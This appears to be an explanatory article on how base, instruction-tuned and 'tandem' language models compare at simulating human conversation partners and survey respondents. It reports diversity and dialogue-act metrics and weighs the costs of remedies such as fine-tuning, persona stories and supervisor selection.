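Researchers compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and chats with AI assistants. On three of the collections, they used MAUVE, a measure of how closely two sets of texts overlap, where 1 means the sets are indistinguishable. The larger base models scored 0.95–0.97, and the post-trained models scored substantially lower.

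Instruction-tuned models can go wrong when playing a role. In one travel-planning task, a simulated user had ten private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker asked how the user was, the human and the base model each replied with a short greeting. The instruction-tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across models, instruction-tuned versions expressed 2.8–6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9–1.2 for base models.

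#### How a tandem model works

A base model's messages sometimes stray from the subject or from what the speaker wants. Kang and colleagues therefore paired the base model with an instruction-tuned supervisor. The base model writes several candidate messages, and the supervisor chooses the one that best fits the conversation. The supervisor cannot edit the messages, so all the wording comes from the base model.

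The tandem model's MAUVE scores were nearly the same as the base models', and its replies to the same conversation were almost as varied. It also best reproduced the sequence of actions in human conversations, such as making a request and then supplying a detail. The table shows the distance between the models' patterns and people's for single actions and for sequences of three (0 means identical).

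| Model | Single actions | Sequences of three |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.088 | 0.280 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 0.181 | 0.330 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, instruction-tuned | 0.195 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.119 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.180 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.184 | 0.389 |

The base models' advantage is small for Mistral and absent for Qwen2.5. Some of the differences may also come from the prompts, since base models continued the dialogue while post-trained models received an instruction to simulate a user. Even so, the tandem result shows that an instruction-tuned model can choose suitable human-like messages that it would be unlikely to write itself.

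In an opinion survey, selection could narrow the answers again. Suppose the base model agrees with a statement 60% of the time and writes eight candidate answers. At least one will agree 99.9% of the time, so a supervisor that picks an agreeing answer whenever there is one would make the population almost unanimous. To avoid this, the supervisor would have to reject only unusable answers and choose among the rest at random.

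*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) also applies base models to opinion surveys, which the conversation studies don't cover. A base model first writes life stories in response to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself". The researchers then ask the model about each fictional author's age, education and other traits, and match each real respondent to a story with similar traits. When base models continued from these stories, their answers came closer to the opinion distributions in Pew Research Center surveys than those of models using earlier persona methods, including for under-represented groups.

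This success is consistent with post-training as a cause, but the remedy changes both the model and the persona, so the new persona could also explain it. A long first-person story contains more information than a list of attributes and resembles the text base models were trained on. Matching the distribution of opinions also doesn't show that each story produces the answers of the real person paired with it.

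### What the remedies cost

The methods differ in how much access they require and in what they put at risk.

| Remedy | What a researcher needs | Main cost in quality or control |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas or lists of answers | Any assistant | The range widens, but the shares may be wrong |
| Higher temperature | Control of the sampling settings | Long answers become incoherent |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Thousands of relevant answers | Averages and individual predictions can get worse |
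| Soft Preference Learning | Control of preference training | Less reward, and smaller differences between personas |
| Stance-distribution matching | Control of training and a target distribution | Results depend on the judging model and the chosen target |
| Tandem model | A base model's weights and a supervisor | Several drafts for each answer, and less predictable content |

Base models may also produce harmful text that post-training would have suppressed. Kang and colleagues regard some of this text as realistic, for example in a simulation of an online community, and suggest that the supervisor could filter it where necessary. Both base and post-trained models are poor at simulating a person's ignorance. Kang and colleagues are exploring a supervisor that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, then allows the base model to use the fact with that probability.

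Several of the remedies also require the human data that a simulated survey is supposed to replace. Fine-tuning requires people's answers, the best attribute selection requires a survey containing the target question, and stance-distribution matching requires someone to decide what the distribution should be. Without such data, researchers can still vary the prompts or use a base model, but they cannot check whether the added variety matches any real population.
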